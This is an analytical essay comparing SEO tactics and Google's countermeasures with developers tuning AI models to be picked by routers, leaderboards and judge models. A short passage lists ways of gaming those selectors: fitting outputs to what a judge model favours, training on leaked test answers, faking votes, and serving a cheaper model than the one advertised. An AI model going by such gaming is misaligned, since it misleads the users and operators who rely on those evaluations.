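# Lessons from search engine optimization for AI models tuned to be selected

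## How AI models are chosen automatically, and what optimizing for selection means

Automatic model selection means using software to decide which AI model answers a request, or which company's servers run the model. Most of these models are large language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text and which write answers, code or instructions for other programs. A company with an AI product used to pick one model by hand and keep it. As of late 2026, there are hundreds to pick from, at very different prices, and many companies leave part of the choice to software. The companies that the software chooses get the traffic and revenue, so developers have a reason to tune their models to be chosen.

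Web site owners have had the same reason to optimize for selection since the 1990s. A search engine copies pages from across the web, indexes their contents, and answers each query with a list of pages, ranked by a formula that estimates how useful each one will be. People mostly click on results near the top, so a higher rank brings visitors and money. Search engine optimization (SEO) means changing a web site so that it ranks higher, whether by honest means, such as giving a page a clear title, or dishonest ones, such as filling it with hidden text that only the search engine reads. A search engine and the software that picks a model are both selectors, meaning automated systems that decide which page, model, host or tool gets used or ranked first.

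### Four kinds of selector

A router sends each incoming request to one of several models. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) describes the aim as finding the cheapest model likely to give an acceptable answer. Each model has a cost c(x) and an expected quality q(x) on a request x, and the router's operator wants to minimize average cost while keeping average quality above a set minimum. Since q(x) isn't known before the model answers, the router has to estimate it, using hand-written rules or a predictor trained on past results. A developer who can influence that estimate can influence which model the router chooses.

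Some routers sit inside a single company's product. The idea reached the general public with GPT-5, when OpenAI's ChatGPT began to switch between models based on the complexity of the prompt, according to 潘's article *当AI账单失控，模型路由器成为企业降本新宠* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The company that runs such a router also pays for the computing, so *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (2026) treats the company as weighing the cost of serving a user against the risk that the user leaves.

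Other routers belong to gateways, services that give a customer one connection to many developers' models. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) describes a router from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare that scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context before it picks a model. In Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten points below that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost. OpenRouter, another gateway company, lets the customer set a preference between cost and quality on a scale from 0 to 10. 潘 reports that its automatic router chose Google's cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite about a third of the time and OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.5 only about a tenth of the time.

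Public leaderboards affect selection indirectly, when a buyer uses them to draw up a shortlist or an engineer uses the results to build a router. They rank models by test results or by votes. On Arena, the best-known leaderboard based on votes, people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Malte Ubl wrote in TechRadar in August 2026 (*What AI usage is really telling us about enterprise adoption*) that many public conversations about AI still focus on who ranks highest, but Ubl thinks the question is becoming less useful to companies that already run AI in production.

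Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) model this competition as a contest in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*. Each developer divides its investment among capabilities such as mathematics and coding. Its payoff is its average probability of beating each rival, weighted by category, minus what it spent. They assume only that developers care how they stand relative to competitors, not that they aim at one leaderboard. In data from Arena and OpenRouter, they found that developers improved more in the categories where they lagged, and that the top of the field became increasingly crowded.

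The third kind of selector is a language model. A judge model scores or compares the answers of other models, which is far cheaper than paying people to read them, and a leaderboard or a router can use the results. A language model can also choose between models without reading their answers. 潘 describes how Hunter Bown, who works on agents at the company Arcee AI, gives a cheap DeepSeek model a list of models and asks it which one suits the prompt. The choice then depends on the list and on what the DeepSeek model learned about the candidates in training.

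After a customer chooses a model, a marketplace such as OpenRouter still has to choose a host, which is a company that runs the model on its own servers and sells access. If a model is open-weight, meaning that its developer has published the trained parameters so that anyone can run it, many hosts may sell it at different prices and speeds. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compared demand for open-weight models with the number of hosts that offered them. Heavily used models tended to have many hosts, but the reasoning model QwQ-32B had a fair number of hosts and little traffic. A host therefore cannot count on requests just because it lists a model, and for popular models it competes with others selling nominally the same thing.

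### The growth of routing in 2026

Routers are spreading mainly because AI bills are large. Agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by calling models repeatedly, can spend thousands of dollars during a developer's lunch break. *Why every company wants an AI model router right now* (Goldman, 2026) cites a study in which 62% of organizations said that an unexpected AI expense had materially altered a business decision over the past year. Companies told Goldman that routing cuts the cost of running models by double-digit percentages, in some cases up to 30%. Ramp, which offers a free router through 2026, advertises average savings of 40%.

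It is easy to see where such savings could come from. Suppose the expensive model costs ρ times as much per request as the cheap one, and the router sends it a fraction φ of the requests. Elbakoury and colleagues give the factor by which the bill shrinks, compared with using the expensive model for everything, as

R = ρ / (φρ + 1 − φ).

With ρ = 25 and φ = 0.05, R is about 11. With φ = 0.02, it is about 17. These figures assume that hard requests are no longer than easy ones, but hard requests are often longer. If the 2% of requests that go to the expensive model each use a hundred times as many tokens (the fragments of text by which developers bill) as the others, R drops from 17 to about 1.5. This may be part of why the savings that vendors advertise are so much smaller than one would expect from the price gaps between models.

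By November 2026, Frontier's market guide *Rent the Models. Own the Rules* (2026) had profiled 56 routers and gateways. Salesforce and Databricks were building routing into their platforms, and *OpenRouter challenger closes seed round* (Capelouto, 2026) described the startup TrustedRouter as one of a growing number of routing firms. Free routing software also spread. vLLM's *Beyond a Single Model* (2026) reports more than 300,000 downloads of the models behind its Semantic Router in under a year, and the Agentic AI Foundation took in another open-source project, Agent Router.

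In the largest deal, the payments company Stripe agreed in August to buy OpenRouter. OpenRouter (2026) reported handling more than 10 trillion tokens a day, from over 400 models, for more than 10 million developers and companies. Stripe did not disclose the price, but Dina (2026), in *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+*, cites one report of $7.5 billion and another of more than $8 billion. Investors had reportedly valued the company at $1.3 billion months earlier (Fortune, *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter*, 2026).

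However, Elbakoury and colleagues say that most production systems still send every request to one fixed model, and at least one vendor has given up on routing. Manifest's *Everyone is building LLM routers, we deprecated ours* recounts how the company launched a router in March, tried it on 7,000 users for four months, and then withdrew it. One problem was that a prompt reveals little about how hard the task is. For example, "improve the tests in this repository" is trivial for a personal web page and very hard for the Linux kernel. Another was that developers charge 75% to 90% less for text that a model has recently processed, and customers lose this discount if they change models in the middle of a job. These are good reasons to expect less routing within long tasks, but they matter less for the choice of model at the start of a task, and hardly at all for leaderboards and marketplaces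 of hosts.

### What being picked is worth

Menlo Ventures, an investor in both Anthropic and OpenRouter, estimates in *2026* (2026) that businesses spend $177 billion on using AI, up from $33 billion a year earlier. Shares of this spending can shift quickly. Within the year, Anthropic's share of what enterprises pay for direct access to models rose from 40% to 55%, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%. A growing share of use also comes from software. Agents account for 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, and much of what a model writes for an agent is never read by a person, so users are less likely to notice that a worse model has taken over.

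High traffic does not always bring high revenue, however. In August, *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (Mills, 2026) reported that the five most popular models on OpenRouter were all open-weight or open-source and that Anthropic had none in the top ten. Yet by Menlo Ventures' count, open models made up 19% of enterprise usage and only 4% of the spending. Part of the discrepancy comes from who uses OpenRouter. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes OpenRouter's buyers as application developers who want to be able to switch, which makes them the segment most sensitive to price and capability. Large enterprises with negotiated contracts are not among them.

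Mills attributes a steep fall in average token costs since May to leading developers cutting prices to win back share. But *State of AI* (2026), a study of earlier OpenRouter usage, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Because the study compared models of different quality, it doesn't show how much a developer would gain from a price cut. It does suggest that price alone explains little of which models get chosen, leaving plenty of room for measures of quality to influence the choice.

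A model that looks best on the day a company chooses may also keep the business for some time after a better one appears, because models are often slow to replace. In a survey by Marshall (*Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, 2026), 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system within the past year. Of those, 70% said the swap took a few weeks or more of extra engineering, and only 13% said it was close to a change of settings. Developers have begun to control which intermediaries can offer their models. Since November 20, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) have required any service that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models to get approval first.

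### Signals, improvement and gaming

A selector cannot observe what an answer is worth to the user, so it relies on measurable signals of that value, such as a benchmark score, a share of votes or a judge model's grade. Raising a signal by making answers more valuable is improvement, and raising it without making them more valuable is gaming. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) illustrates the distinction with loan applicants, who can do some things that only make them look more creditworthy and others that actually make them more creditworthy.

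In a hypothetical example, a selector chooses between two models, A and B, by picking the one with the higher score. Each model's value is the number of requests out of 100 that it answers to the user's satisfaction.

| | Value of A | Score of A | Value of B | Score of B | Selector picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 80 | 74 | 74 | A |
| B's developer raises only the score | 80 | 80 | 74 | 82 | B |
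| B's developer raises the value | 80 | 80 | 82 | 82 | B |

The selector receives identical scores in the middle and bottom rows, and B wins all the traffic in both. Out of every million requests, 60,000 fewer end well in the middle row and 20,000 more do in the bottom row.

The example also shows why a crowded field is a problem. B's developer had to add more than six points to the score. If A had led by only one point, a much smaller change would have been enough, so the crowding that Raman and colleagues found probably makes gaming easier. Their own model leaves out gaming, since it assumes that developers spend only on capabilities and that capabilities alone decide who wins.

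Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, give the distinction an exact form. Let Y be the quality that the selector's operator cares about, and f the rule that turns measured features into a score. Each candidate changes its features in whatever way gains the most score for the least cost. The improvement that the rule brings about is then

I(f) = E[Y after the candidates adapt to f] − E[Y before].

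If I(f) is positive, the rule encourages improvement; otherwise it encourages gaming. In the paper's example, a software company filters job applicants by their contributions to open-source projects, and applicants respond by contributing more. The company gets better applicants if contributing makes people better engineers, but if good engineers merely happen to contribute more, the applicants have more contributions without being any better at the job. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what causes what, and the paper proves that designing a rule that reliably rewards improvement requires solving a causal problem of this kind.

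More encouragingly, they also find that a rule can encourage improvement even when it relies entirely on a feature that has no effect on quality, provided that the easiest way to raise the feature also raises quality. A selector can therefore use an imperfect signal as long as faking it is harder than improving the model.

### Three kinds of tuning

A developer who wants its model chosen more often can make the model better, for example by training it to write working code more often. It can also fit the model to what the selector measures, for example by finding out which answer length and layout a judge model scores highest and training toward them. Or it can deceive the selector by training on leaked test answers, arranging false votes, or, if it also hosts models, advertising one model and serving a cheaper one.

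Few people would object to better code or defend false votes, but fitting a model to its selector is disputed because the same change can be an improvement for one user and gaming for another. Headings and bullet points help a person skimming instructions but are useless or harmful to a program that needs a single number. A developer who adds them everywhere because a judge model scores them higher may not know which effect is larger, and the selector's operator may not know either.

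People who agree on the facts could still disagree about whether a developer is gaming the selector. Miller and colleagues point out that calling something gaming is often a moral judgement, usually made from the standpoint of whoever operates the system. They cite Ziewitz's case study of how such adaptation in SEO comes to count as ethical or unethical, and an argument by Burrell and colleagues that people may have a legitimate claim to some control over the rules used to judge them. A developer could similarly argue that if the selector rewards short answers, ignoring this would lose traffic to a rival with a worse model and shorter answers, without clearly helping anyone.

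The best argument against fitting is what happens when everybody does it repeatedly. *CHASE* (2026) simulated authors who rewrote their documents over 20 rounds to score well on a fixed ranking signal from a language model. Across six subject domains, the features that the ranking favored became a weaker guide to independently judged quality, though the pattern varied considerably between domains. The simulation used documents rather than AI models, and its signal stayed fixed, whereas the operator of a real selector can revise the signal. Still, it gives some reason to think that a signal can stop indicating quality even when nobody lies.

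The remaining questions are how developers might tune their models to be selected, given what each kind of selector measures, and which of the practices search engines adopted against manipulated pages would also protect model selection from manipulation.

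## Link spam: how web sites gamed PageRank and how Google answered

Early web search engines ranked a page mainly by the words on it, which the page's owner could change at any time. Brin and Page reported in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998) that numerous companies already specialized in manipulating search engines for profit. Results could be poor even without manipulation. For the query "Bill Clinton", one major search engine returned a page containing only a picture and the words "Bill Clinton Sucks", because it scored a very short page that repeats the query as a close match. In November 1997, only one of the top four commercial search engines listed itself among the first ten results for its own name.

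Brin and Page, who were then building Google at Stanford University, proposed to rely heavily on links to rank pages. Scholars had long treated citations as rough evidence that a paper matters, and a link is a kind of citation. Owners can claim anything on their own pages, but they seemed to need other people to link to them. Google also treated a link's text as a description of the page it led to, because outsiders often describe a page more accurately than its owner does.

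### How PageRank works

PageRank, the score that Google computed from links, depends on how many pages link to a page and on how high those pages score themselves. In the version used by Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, the score of page i is

p(i) = (1 − c)/N + c × Σ p(j)/out(j).

Here N is the number of pages on the web, the sum runs over every page j that links to page i, and out(j) is the number of links on page j. The damping factor c is usually 0.85, so a page passes on 85% of its score, split evenly among the pages it links to. Each score depends on others, so a computer starts with a guess for each one and recalculates them all until they barely change. Brin and Page could do this for 26 million pages in a few hours.

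One way to explain PageRank is to imagine a surfer who clicks on links at random. At each page, the surfer follows one of the links with probability c, and otherwise gets bored and jumps to a random page on the web. A page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends there in the long run.

A page with no incoming links still scores (1 − c)/N, because the surfer sometimes lands on it by chance. This score is tiny, but every page gets it, and pages are easy to create.

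### What a link farm gains

A link farm is a group of pages that one person controls and links together to raise the score of a target page. Suppose that k boosting pages each have a single link, to the target, and that the target links back to all of them and to nothing else. Nobody outside the farm links to it. If p is the target's score and b the score of each boosting page, the PageRank formula gives

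b = (1 − c)/N + c × p/k

p = (1 − c)/N + c × k × b.

Putting the first equation into the second gives p = (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N + c²p, and therefore

p = (1 − c)(ck + 1) / ((1 − c²)N) = (ck + 1) / ((1 + c)N).

On a web of a million pages, with c = 0.85 and 1,000 boosting pages, the target scores 851/1,850,000, or about 0.00046. If every page has at least one link, the average score is one millionth, so the target scores about 460 times the average even though nobody else links to it.

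The whole farm has exactly as much score as 1,001 average pages, but its owner has collected 46% of it on one page, leaving each boosting page with 0.54 times the average. The method has no natural limit, because each additional boosting page adds another 0.46 times the average to the target, for as long as the owner can pay for domains and hosting.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina proved that this arrangement gives the target the highest score possible with the same pages, tied only with variants in which the target links back to just some of the boosting pages. The links back matter a great deal because they usually send the surfer around the farm again, whereas without them the surfer leaves after reaching the target. Two cooperating farm owners can raise their targets' scores further by replacing the links from the targets to the boosting pages with links between the two targets. Less of the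 score then goes to pages that nobody is meant to visit.

| Arrangement, with 1,000 boosting pages per farm | Score of each target, as a multiple of the average page |
|---|---|
| Target links only to outside pages that never lead back | 128 |
| Target links back to its boosting pages | 460 |
| Two farms, whose targets link only to each other | 851 |

Larger alliances are less stable. In an example with ten farms of 1,000 to 10,000 boosting pages each, linking every target to every other raised all ten scores, and the smallest farm gained the most. When the targets formed a ring instead, the largest farm scored less than it would have alone, so its owner would have a reason to leave or to charge the other owners for keeping it in the alliance.

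Links from real sites help a link farm more than extra pages of its own. By the same paper's formulas, an outside link that carries the whole score of one average page raises the target's score as much as 6.7 additional boosting pages. A link from a page with a hundred times the average score and ten links on it raises the target's score as much as about 67 boosting pages. Getting one link on a popular site may therefore be cheaper than building and maintaining dozens of fake pages.

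These figures overstate what a farm could achieve, since PageRank was only one of several things that determined a page's position, and a high score would not make a page about used cars appear in a search for gerbils. But links also affected which searches a page appeared in. *The Google Dilemma* (Grimmelmann, 2009) recounts how a student named Adam Mathes exploited this in 2001. He asked readers of his blog to link to a friend's home page with the words "talentless hack", and within a few weeks the friend was the first result for that phrase. Mathes called the technique Googlebombing. It worked without fake pages, as long as people were willing to make links for a reason other than the one Google assumed.

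### Search King and the sale of links

Google made buying links easier by publishing rounded PageRank scores. According to Pinsent Masons' *Google wins search rankings case*, anyone could download a free tool that showed a page's PageRank on a ten-point scale. Search King, a web hosting company in Oklahoma City, ran the PR Ad Network, which placed clients' advertisements and links on other people's highly ranked sites and charged according to each site's PageRank.

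In 2002 Search King's PageRank fell from 8 to 4 overnight. Its chief executive, Bob Massa, told reporters that Google had downgraded sites in the three-month-old network after learning how it priced its advertisements, according to InternetNews' *Search Engine Marketer, Ad Network Sues Google*. Search King sued Google for interfering with its contracts. Google restored the company's score that November, but Massa continued the case "as a matter of principle".

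Samson's *Search King, Inc. v. Google Technology, Inc* summarizes the case's first order, in which a federal court refused in January 2003 to make Google restore the rankings. Google conceded that it had intentionally lowered them below what its normal algorithm would have produced, and argued that selling advertising on highly ranked sites undermined PageRank's integrity. The court held that a PageRank is an opinion about a site's significance, protected by the First Amendment unless provably false. Google therefore had no duty to rank Search King in any particular way, or to list it at all. In May the court dismissed the case on the same grounds.

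The ruling gave Google a lot of freedom to act against link sellers, and Grimmelmann thinks it was right, because junk from link farms would otherwise overrun the results. But Google's position was awkward, because it usually defended offensive or surprising results by saying that they came from an automatic process, not from its staff's beliefs. Princeton CITP's *No Injunction for SearchKing* discusses comments in which a person claiming to be Search King's lawyer pointed out that Google had a patent on PageRank and that its inventors had presented it as objective, and asked how anyone could invent an opinion.

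Massa's complaint about procedure seems stronger to me than the complaint about free speech, because it holds even if Google was right about the links.

He said Search King had broken no law, yet was "accused, judged and executed without so much as a notice of ..." Google had not told the company what it had done wrong or how to fix it, and under the court's reasoning Google did not have to.

### TrustRank: starting from sites that people have checked

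Punishing link sellers one at a time is slow and does nothing about farms that nobody has noticed. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, proposed a more systematic defense. They observed that good pages seldom link to bad ones, though the reverse is common. If people check a small number of sites by hand, a computer can follow links from the good ones to find others that are probably good.

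To choose which sites to check, the team first ran PageRank with every link reversed, which gives high scores to sites from which a surfer can reach much of the web. Spammers were common at the top of this list, partly because some had copied an entire web directory, including its links. The team took the top 25,000 sites, kept the roughly 7,900 listed in a major directory, and examined 1,250 of these by hand. They accepted only 178 as seeds, each controlled by an identifiable institution such as a university, government body or company.

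The second step spreads trust from the seeds with a small change to the PageRank formula:

t(i) = (1 − c) × d(i) + c × Σ t(j)/out(j).

The value of d(i) is 1/178 for each of the 178 seeds and zero for every other site. Trust fades by 15% with each link. A site with many links passes only a little trust through each one, on the theory that people choose links less carefully when they make hundreds of them.

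This removes the free score on which link farms depend. If no trusted site links to a farm's thousand boosting pages, those pages have no trust to pass on, and the target scores zero however many more pages its owner adds. A farm can still gain from outside links, but only from sites that have some trust.

The team tested the method on 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed in August 2003. They sorted the sites by PageRank into 20 groups, each with 5% of the total score, then sorted them by TrustRank into groups with the same numbers of sites. Gyöngyi judged a sample of 1,000 sites by hand. Of these, 748 were usable, and 135 of the usable sites were spam. Almost 20% of the sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam, compared with virtually none in the top five TrustRank groups. Spam sites from that second PageRank group fell by seven groups on average under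 TrustRank, while reputable sites mostly stayed where they were.

TrustRank worked much less well further down the ranking, where 31% of the usable sites in the eleventh group were spam. The method can protect the first page of results for popular searches, but it can't separate spam from good sites that are new and obscure. More than 13 million sites had no incoming links, so they all received zero trust. The results also depend on one inventor's judgment, because the team could not find an independent expert with enough time. That inventor had learned from watching professional spam hunters.

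A year later, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina reported using a similar idea to find the farms themselves. They computed each site's score twice, once normally and once with the random jumps going only to known good sites. If most of a site's score disappeared in the second calculation, that score probably came from boosting. About 95% of the 25,000 sites this test picked out were targets of very large link farms. They also described two methods that look for suspicious patterns of links, and noted a weakness in each. Careful spammers can evade one by making their farms irregular, and the other can wrongly flag a group of bloggers who often link to each other.

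### Comment spam and nofollow

Once links from real sites counted more than links from fake ones, spammers had a reason to put their links on real sites. The easiest places were pages where anyone could write, such as blog comments and guestbooks. A spammer's program could post "Visit my discount pharmaceuticals site" on thousands of blogs, and Google would count each link as if the blogger had recommended the pharmacy.

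Google's *Preventing comment spam* (2005) introduced the attribute rel="nofollow" to label links in blog comments. Blogging software adds it to every link that a visitor posts, and Google gives those links no credit when it ranks the sites they lead to. MSN Search and Yahoo also supported the label. The makers of WordPress, Blogger, LiveJournal and other blogging software did too, so most bloggers did not have to do anything. Google stressed that the label was not a negative vote and that the linked site would rank as if the comment did not exist.

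Nofollow corrected an error in how links were counted, since a link in a blog comment was never the blogger's endorsement. It also discarded useful information, because helpful links from knowledgeable readers lost their credit along with the spam. And it relied on bloggers to label links honestly, though they had much less reason to label links that someone paid for than links in strangers' comments. In 2019 Google added separate labels for sponsored links and for links posted by users, and began to treat all three labels as hints that it could disregard.

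### BMW and cloaking

Early in 2006 Google removed the German web site of the car maker BMW from its index for cloaking, which means showing the search engine something different from what visitors get. Cutts's *Ramping up on international webspam* explains that Google's crawler, the program that copies pages for the index, received a page about new cars, while a visitor's browser immediately ran code that redirected it to a completely different page. According to DW's *Google Removes BMW's German Web Site From Search Index* (2006), Google said the crawler's version had multiple references to popular search terms such as "new cars" and "used cars".

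BMW denied misleading anyone. Osborne Clarke's *BMW site blacklisting raises issues* reports that Netbooster, the agency that made the pages, said search engines could not read BMW's site because of the technology it used, so the agency gave them pages they could read. The problem was real, and a faithful text version of the site might have been a reasonable solution. But Google has no practical way to check motives across millions of pages. It can check whether the crawler and the visitor receive the same content, so its rule prohibits showing them different content, whatever the site's motive.

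BMW quickly took down the redirecting pages, and Google put the site back, as Cutts confirmed in *Recent reinclusions*. The penalty was severe but brief, and unlike Search King, BMW knew which rule Google thought it had broken and what it had to remove. A long exclusion would also have harmed people searching for BMW, since the company's own site was obviously the right result for them.

### J.C. Penney and the Penguin update

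In February 2011, The New York Times showed how well bought links could still work. For months, the American department store J.C. Penney had ranked at or near the top for searches as different as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs". For "Samsonite carry on luggage", it ranked above Samsonite. At the newspaper's request, the search expert Doug Pierce investigated and found thousands of links to the store's pages on hundreds of sites, many of them unrelated to anything Penney sold.

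When the newspaper presented its findings, Google lowered Penney's rankings by hand. Between seven and nine in the evening, the store fell from first to 71st for the Samsonite search. Penney said it had not authorized the links, and it fired its search consultants. Penney was a legitimate store that did sell dresses, so the harm to any one searcher was probably small. But it kept its high rankings through the Christmas season at the expense of stores that deserved them more, and Google corrected them only after a journalist investigated.

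Google's broader answer was Penguin, a change to its ranking algorithm launched in April 2012 against link schemes and pages stuffed with keywords. Google said Penguin noticeably affected about 3.1% of queries in English and a larger share in languages with more spam, such as Polish, at about 5%. Panda, an earlier update against low-quality content, had affected about 12%. A site that Penguin demoted could lose much of its traffic, including traffic it owed to honest links. Google ran the update only occasionally, so a site that cleaned up its links had to wait for the next run to recover. The longest wait, from October 2014 to September 2016, was almost two years.

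### Penalties, negative SEO and the disavow tool

Google can respond to a bought link by ignoring it or by penalizing the site it leads to. Ignoring it may be too weak a response. Suppose a shop can spend $2,000 on links that will bring in $10,000 of extra profit if Google counts them, and that Google recognizes such links half of the time. If Google only ignores the links it recognizes, the shop can still expect an average of $5,000 in extra profit for its $2,000, so it still has a reason to buy them.

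- If Google ignores the links that it recognizes, the shop can expect to gain 0.5 × $10,000 − $2,000 = $3,000, so buying them pays.
- If Google also imposes a penalty that costs the shop $20,000, the expected result is a loss of $7,000.

Without a penalty, Google would have to detect more than 80% of bought links to make buying them a bad investment. Its detection was probably nowhere near that good when J.C. Penney, or someone buying for it, was paying for links, so the case for penalties is fairly strong.

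Google can see a link but usually can't see who paid for it, so if bad links bring a penalty, a competitor can plant them, which is called negative SEO. Penney said it had not authorized the links, but an innocent victim would say the same. In the example, a rival who spends $2,000 on links to the shop gives the shop an even chance of losing $20,000 or gaining $10,000, an average loss of $5,000. The rival can do more damage with crude links from obvious spam sites, which are cheaper than convincing ones and more likely to trigger the penalty. A penalty that deters cheating more strongly also lets an attacker do more damage.

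It is hard to know how often such attacks succeeded. Most public evidence comes from site owners whose rankings fell, and they could rarely rule out other causes, such as links they had bought earlier or an unrelated change by Google.

In October 2012 Google gave site owners a partial remedy, the disavow tool. An owner uploads a text file listing the pages or domains whose links Google should ignore. Google stops counting those links as its crawler revisits the pages over the following weeks, much as if they carried the nofollow label. However, it describes the list as only a strong suggestion. The tool let victims of an attack defend themselves, and it let former link buyers disavow links they could no longer get deleted.

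But the tool put the work on innocent site owners, who had to watch for hostile links, tell them apart from harmless ones, and risk disavowing links that were helping. Owners who had bought links could keep them for as long as they worked, then disavow them after getting caught. Google advised most sites not to use the tool.

In September 2016 Google changed Penguin to deal with most of this. The new version ran continuously, so sites no longer had to wait years to recover, and it discounted spam links instead of lowering the whole site's ranking. Rivals who planted links that Google ignored therefore wasted their money. This protection weakens deterrence, which is acceptable only to the extent that Google has become better at recognizing bad links. Google also kept the option of manual penalties for serious cases.

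### Google's link policy since 2022

Google now defines link spam as creating links to or from a site primarily to manipulate search rankings. Its policy covers buying and selling links for ranking, excessive link exchanges, automated link building, and contracts that require a customer to link to a supplier. In 2024 it added low-value content made mainly to manipulate links. Google allows paid links as advertising if the site labels them as sponsored or nofollow, so Search King could sell the same advertisements under today's rules if they carried no ranking credit. Google withdrew the public PageRank scores in 2016, so sellers could no longer use them to price links.

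Google detects much of this spam with SpamBrain, a machine-learning system. Since December 2022 it has used SpamBrain to find sites that buy links and sites that exist mainly to pass links on, and to cancel the credit from those links. Google warns that a site may fall in the results when it loses this credit, and that cleaning up won't restore the lost benefit because the site never deserved it. Google updates its spam detection from time to time, including with a spam update in August and September 2025, but it doesn't publish how many bought links it misses or how many honest ones it cancels, so outsiders can't tell how well the system works. People still sell links, which suggests that at least some buyers think the links escape detection.

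### When an endorsement is good evidence

The Princeton blog post on Search King describes PageRank as extracting the collective judgment of everyone who writes web pages. That was fair as long as most people linked to pages because they found them useful. Link farms break the assumption that different pages represent different people, since one owner's opinion is counted a thousand times. Paid links may come from real pages with real authors and readers, but the endorsement can no longer be assumed to be sincere. Checking identities would therefore help against link farms but not against paid links.

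Google's success made both problems worse. Before Google ranked pages by links, a link to an obscure florist's site was worth only the few visitors who clicked on it, so hardly anyone would have paid for one. Once links affected rankings, they were worth paying for, and people's reasons for making them changed. A test on the web of 1997 could not have revealed this change, because people making links then did not yet know that links were being counted.

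TrustRank suggests that endorsements can stay useful under these conditions if all influence starts with sources that someone has checked and no site gets influence merely for existing. The easiest way for an outsider to rise may then be to make something that the owner of a trusted site wants to link to, although the outsider can still pay for a link. This method puts newcomers at a disadvantage, because they have no endorsements yet and look the same as spammers who have lost theirs.

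Google has also come to rely on evidence other than links. PPC Land's *Google court ruling reveals quality signals derived from webpage content* reports that a September 2025 opinion in the US government's antitrust case against Google cites expert testimony that "most of Google's quality signal is derived from the webpage itself". Links still count, but much of the judgment of quality again depends on page content, which page owners control and where Brin and Page had found so much manipulation.

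## Content farms: how Google tests, rates and penalizes low-quality pages

Around 2010, the hardest pages for Google to judge came from content farms, companies that publish cheap articles in bulk on whatever people are searching for. The best known, eHow's owner Demand Media, produced thousands of articles a day, according to Mail & Guardian's *Google demotes ‘low-quality’ websites in search overhaul* (2011), and paid freelancers about $15 for a typical one. That was too little to pay for much research, but if a thousand views brought in $10 of advertising, the article paid for itself after 1,500 views, or about two a day for two years.

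Real people wrote the articles on content farms, and the articles explained what their titles promised, such as how to boil an egg. The farms did not need hidden text or bought links. Because their pages matched the query, Google needed some way to tell whether they were any good.

### The Panda update

Google responded to content farms with a ranking change, later known as Panda, which it launched in the United States in February 2011. Google reported in *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) that the change noticeably affected 11.8% of queries. Google intended it to lower the rankings of sites that copied others or added little of value, and to raise those of sites with original research, reporting and analysis.

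Google's engineers later said in interviews that they had shown sites to outside raters and asked, for example, whether they would give the site a credit card number or trust its medical advice for a child. The engineers then looked for measurable features that distinguished the trusted sites, and built a classifier, a program that could make the same distinction for sites no rater had seen. Poor pages on one part of a site could lower the rankings of the rest, so owners had a reason to delete filler.

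As evidence that Panda worked, Google compared it with data from a browser extension that let people block sites from their search results. Panda did not use this data, but it addressed 84% of the several dozen most-blocked domains. This is good evidence that Panda caught sites people disliked. The 84% figure doesn't measure how many good sites Panda also caught, since an update that demoted many good sites could score just as well.

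The first outside figures came from the search analytics company SISTRIX, which compared rankings for a million keywords before and after the update. Associated Content seems to have been the biggest content farm to suffer, according to Search Engine Land's *Number Crunchers*, and Weintraub (2011), in *Who got knocked in Google’s algorithm update?*, reported that Mahalo also suffered. But eHow, which many people had assumed was the main target, became more visible.

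About two months later, in April, Google extended Panda to all searches in English and began using data on blocked sites for ranking in what Google (2011) called "high-confidence situations". The additions affected about 2% of US queries, and Search Engine Land's *Google Panda Two Years Later* shows that eHow's visibility fell. Once blocking a site could lower its rank, people had a reason to block their competitors. Google also lost an independent check on Panda, because agreement between Panda and the blocklist means much less when Panda uses the blocklist.

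### How Google tests a ranking change

Google still relies on raters, but their scores do not directly set any page's rank. About 16,000 raters work for outside contractors and follow guidelines of roughly 180 pages, which Google has published in full since 2015. They give two main scores. Page quality is how well a page achieves its purpose, taking into account its originality, the effort behind it, and the reputation of its author and site. "Needs Met" is how well a result answers a particular query. An excellent encyclopedia article about cats should get a high page quality score but the lowest possible Needs Met score for the query "car insurance".

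When an engineer proposes a change to the ranking, Google usually tests it in several steps:

1. Raters score the results of the old and new rankings for a sample of queries. Google combines the scores into a measure it calls information satisfaction, in which results near the top count for more.
2. In side-by-side comparisons, raters see both lists of results for the same query, without knowing which is new, and say which they prefer.
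3. In a live experiment, a small share of real users get the new ranking. Analysts compare what they click on and how often they have to search again.
4. Senior search staff review the results and decide whether to launch the change.

For 2023, Google reported about 719,000 search quality tests, 125,000 side-by-side comparisons, 17,000 live experiments and 4,800 launches. One launch may need many tests, so these numbers do not measure what share of ideas succeed.

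This arrangement makes bribing a rater nearly useless, because one rater could change only a few of the thousands of scores in a test and could not move a particular page up the results. Fooling raters as a group is more promising, because the guidelines describing what they look for are public. Raters have minutes to assess a page, so they may accept an impressive author biography without checking whether the author exists. In 2023 journalists found product reviews on Sports Illustrated's site credited to authors with computer-generated portraits.

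A more basic limitation is that the tests use existing pages, so they measure quality before site owners adapt to the new ranking. Google can only learn how owners adapt by continuing to measure quality after launch.

### Clicks as a signal

Raters cover a tiny fraction of queries and may not know whether a page about an unusual boiler fault is right, but a person whose boiler has that fault often finds out. If that person clicks on a result, returns to the results after five seconds and picks another, the first page probably did not help.

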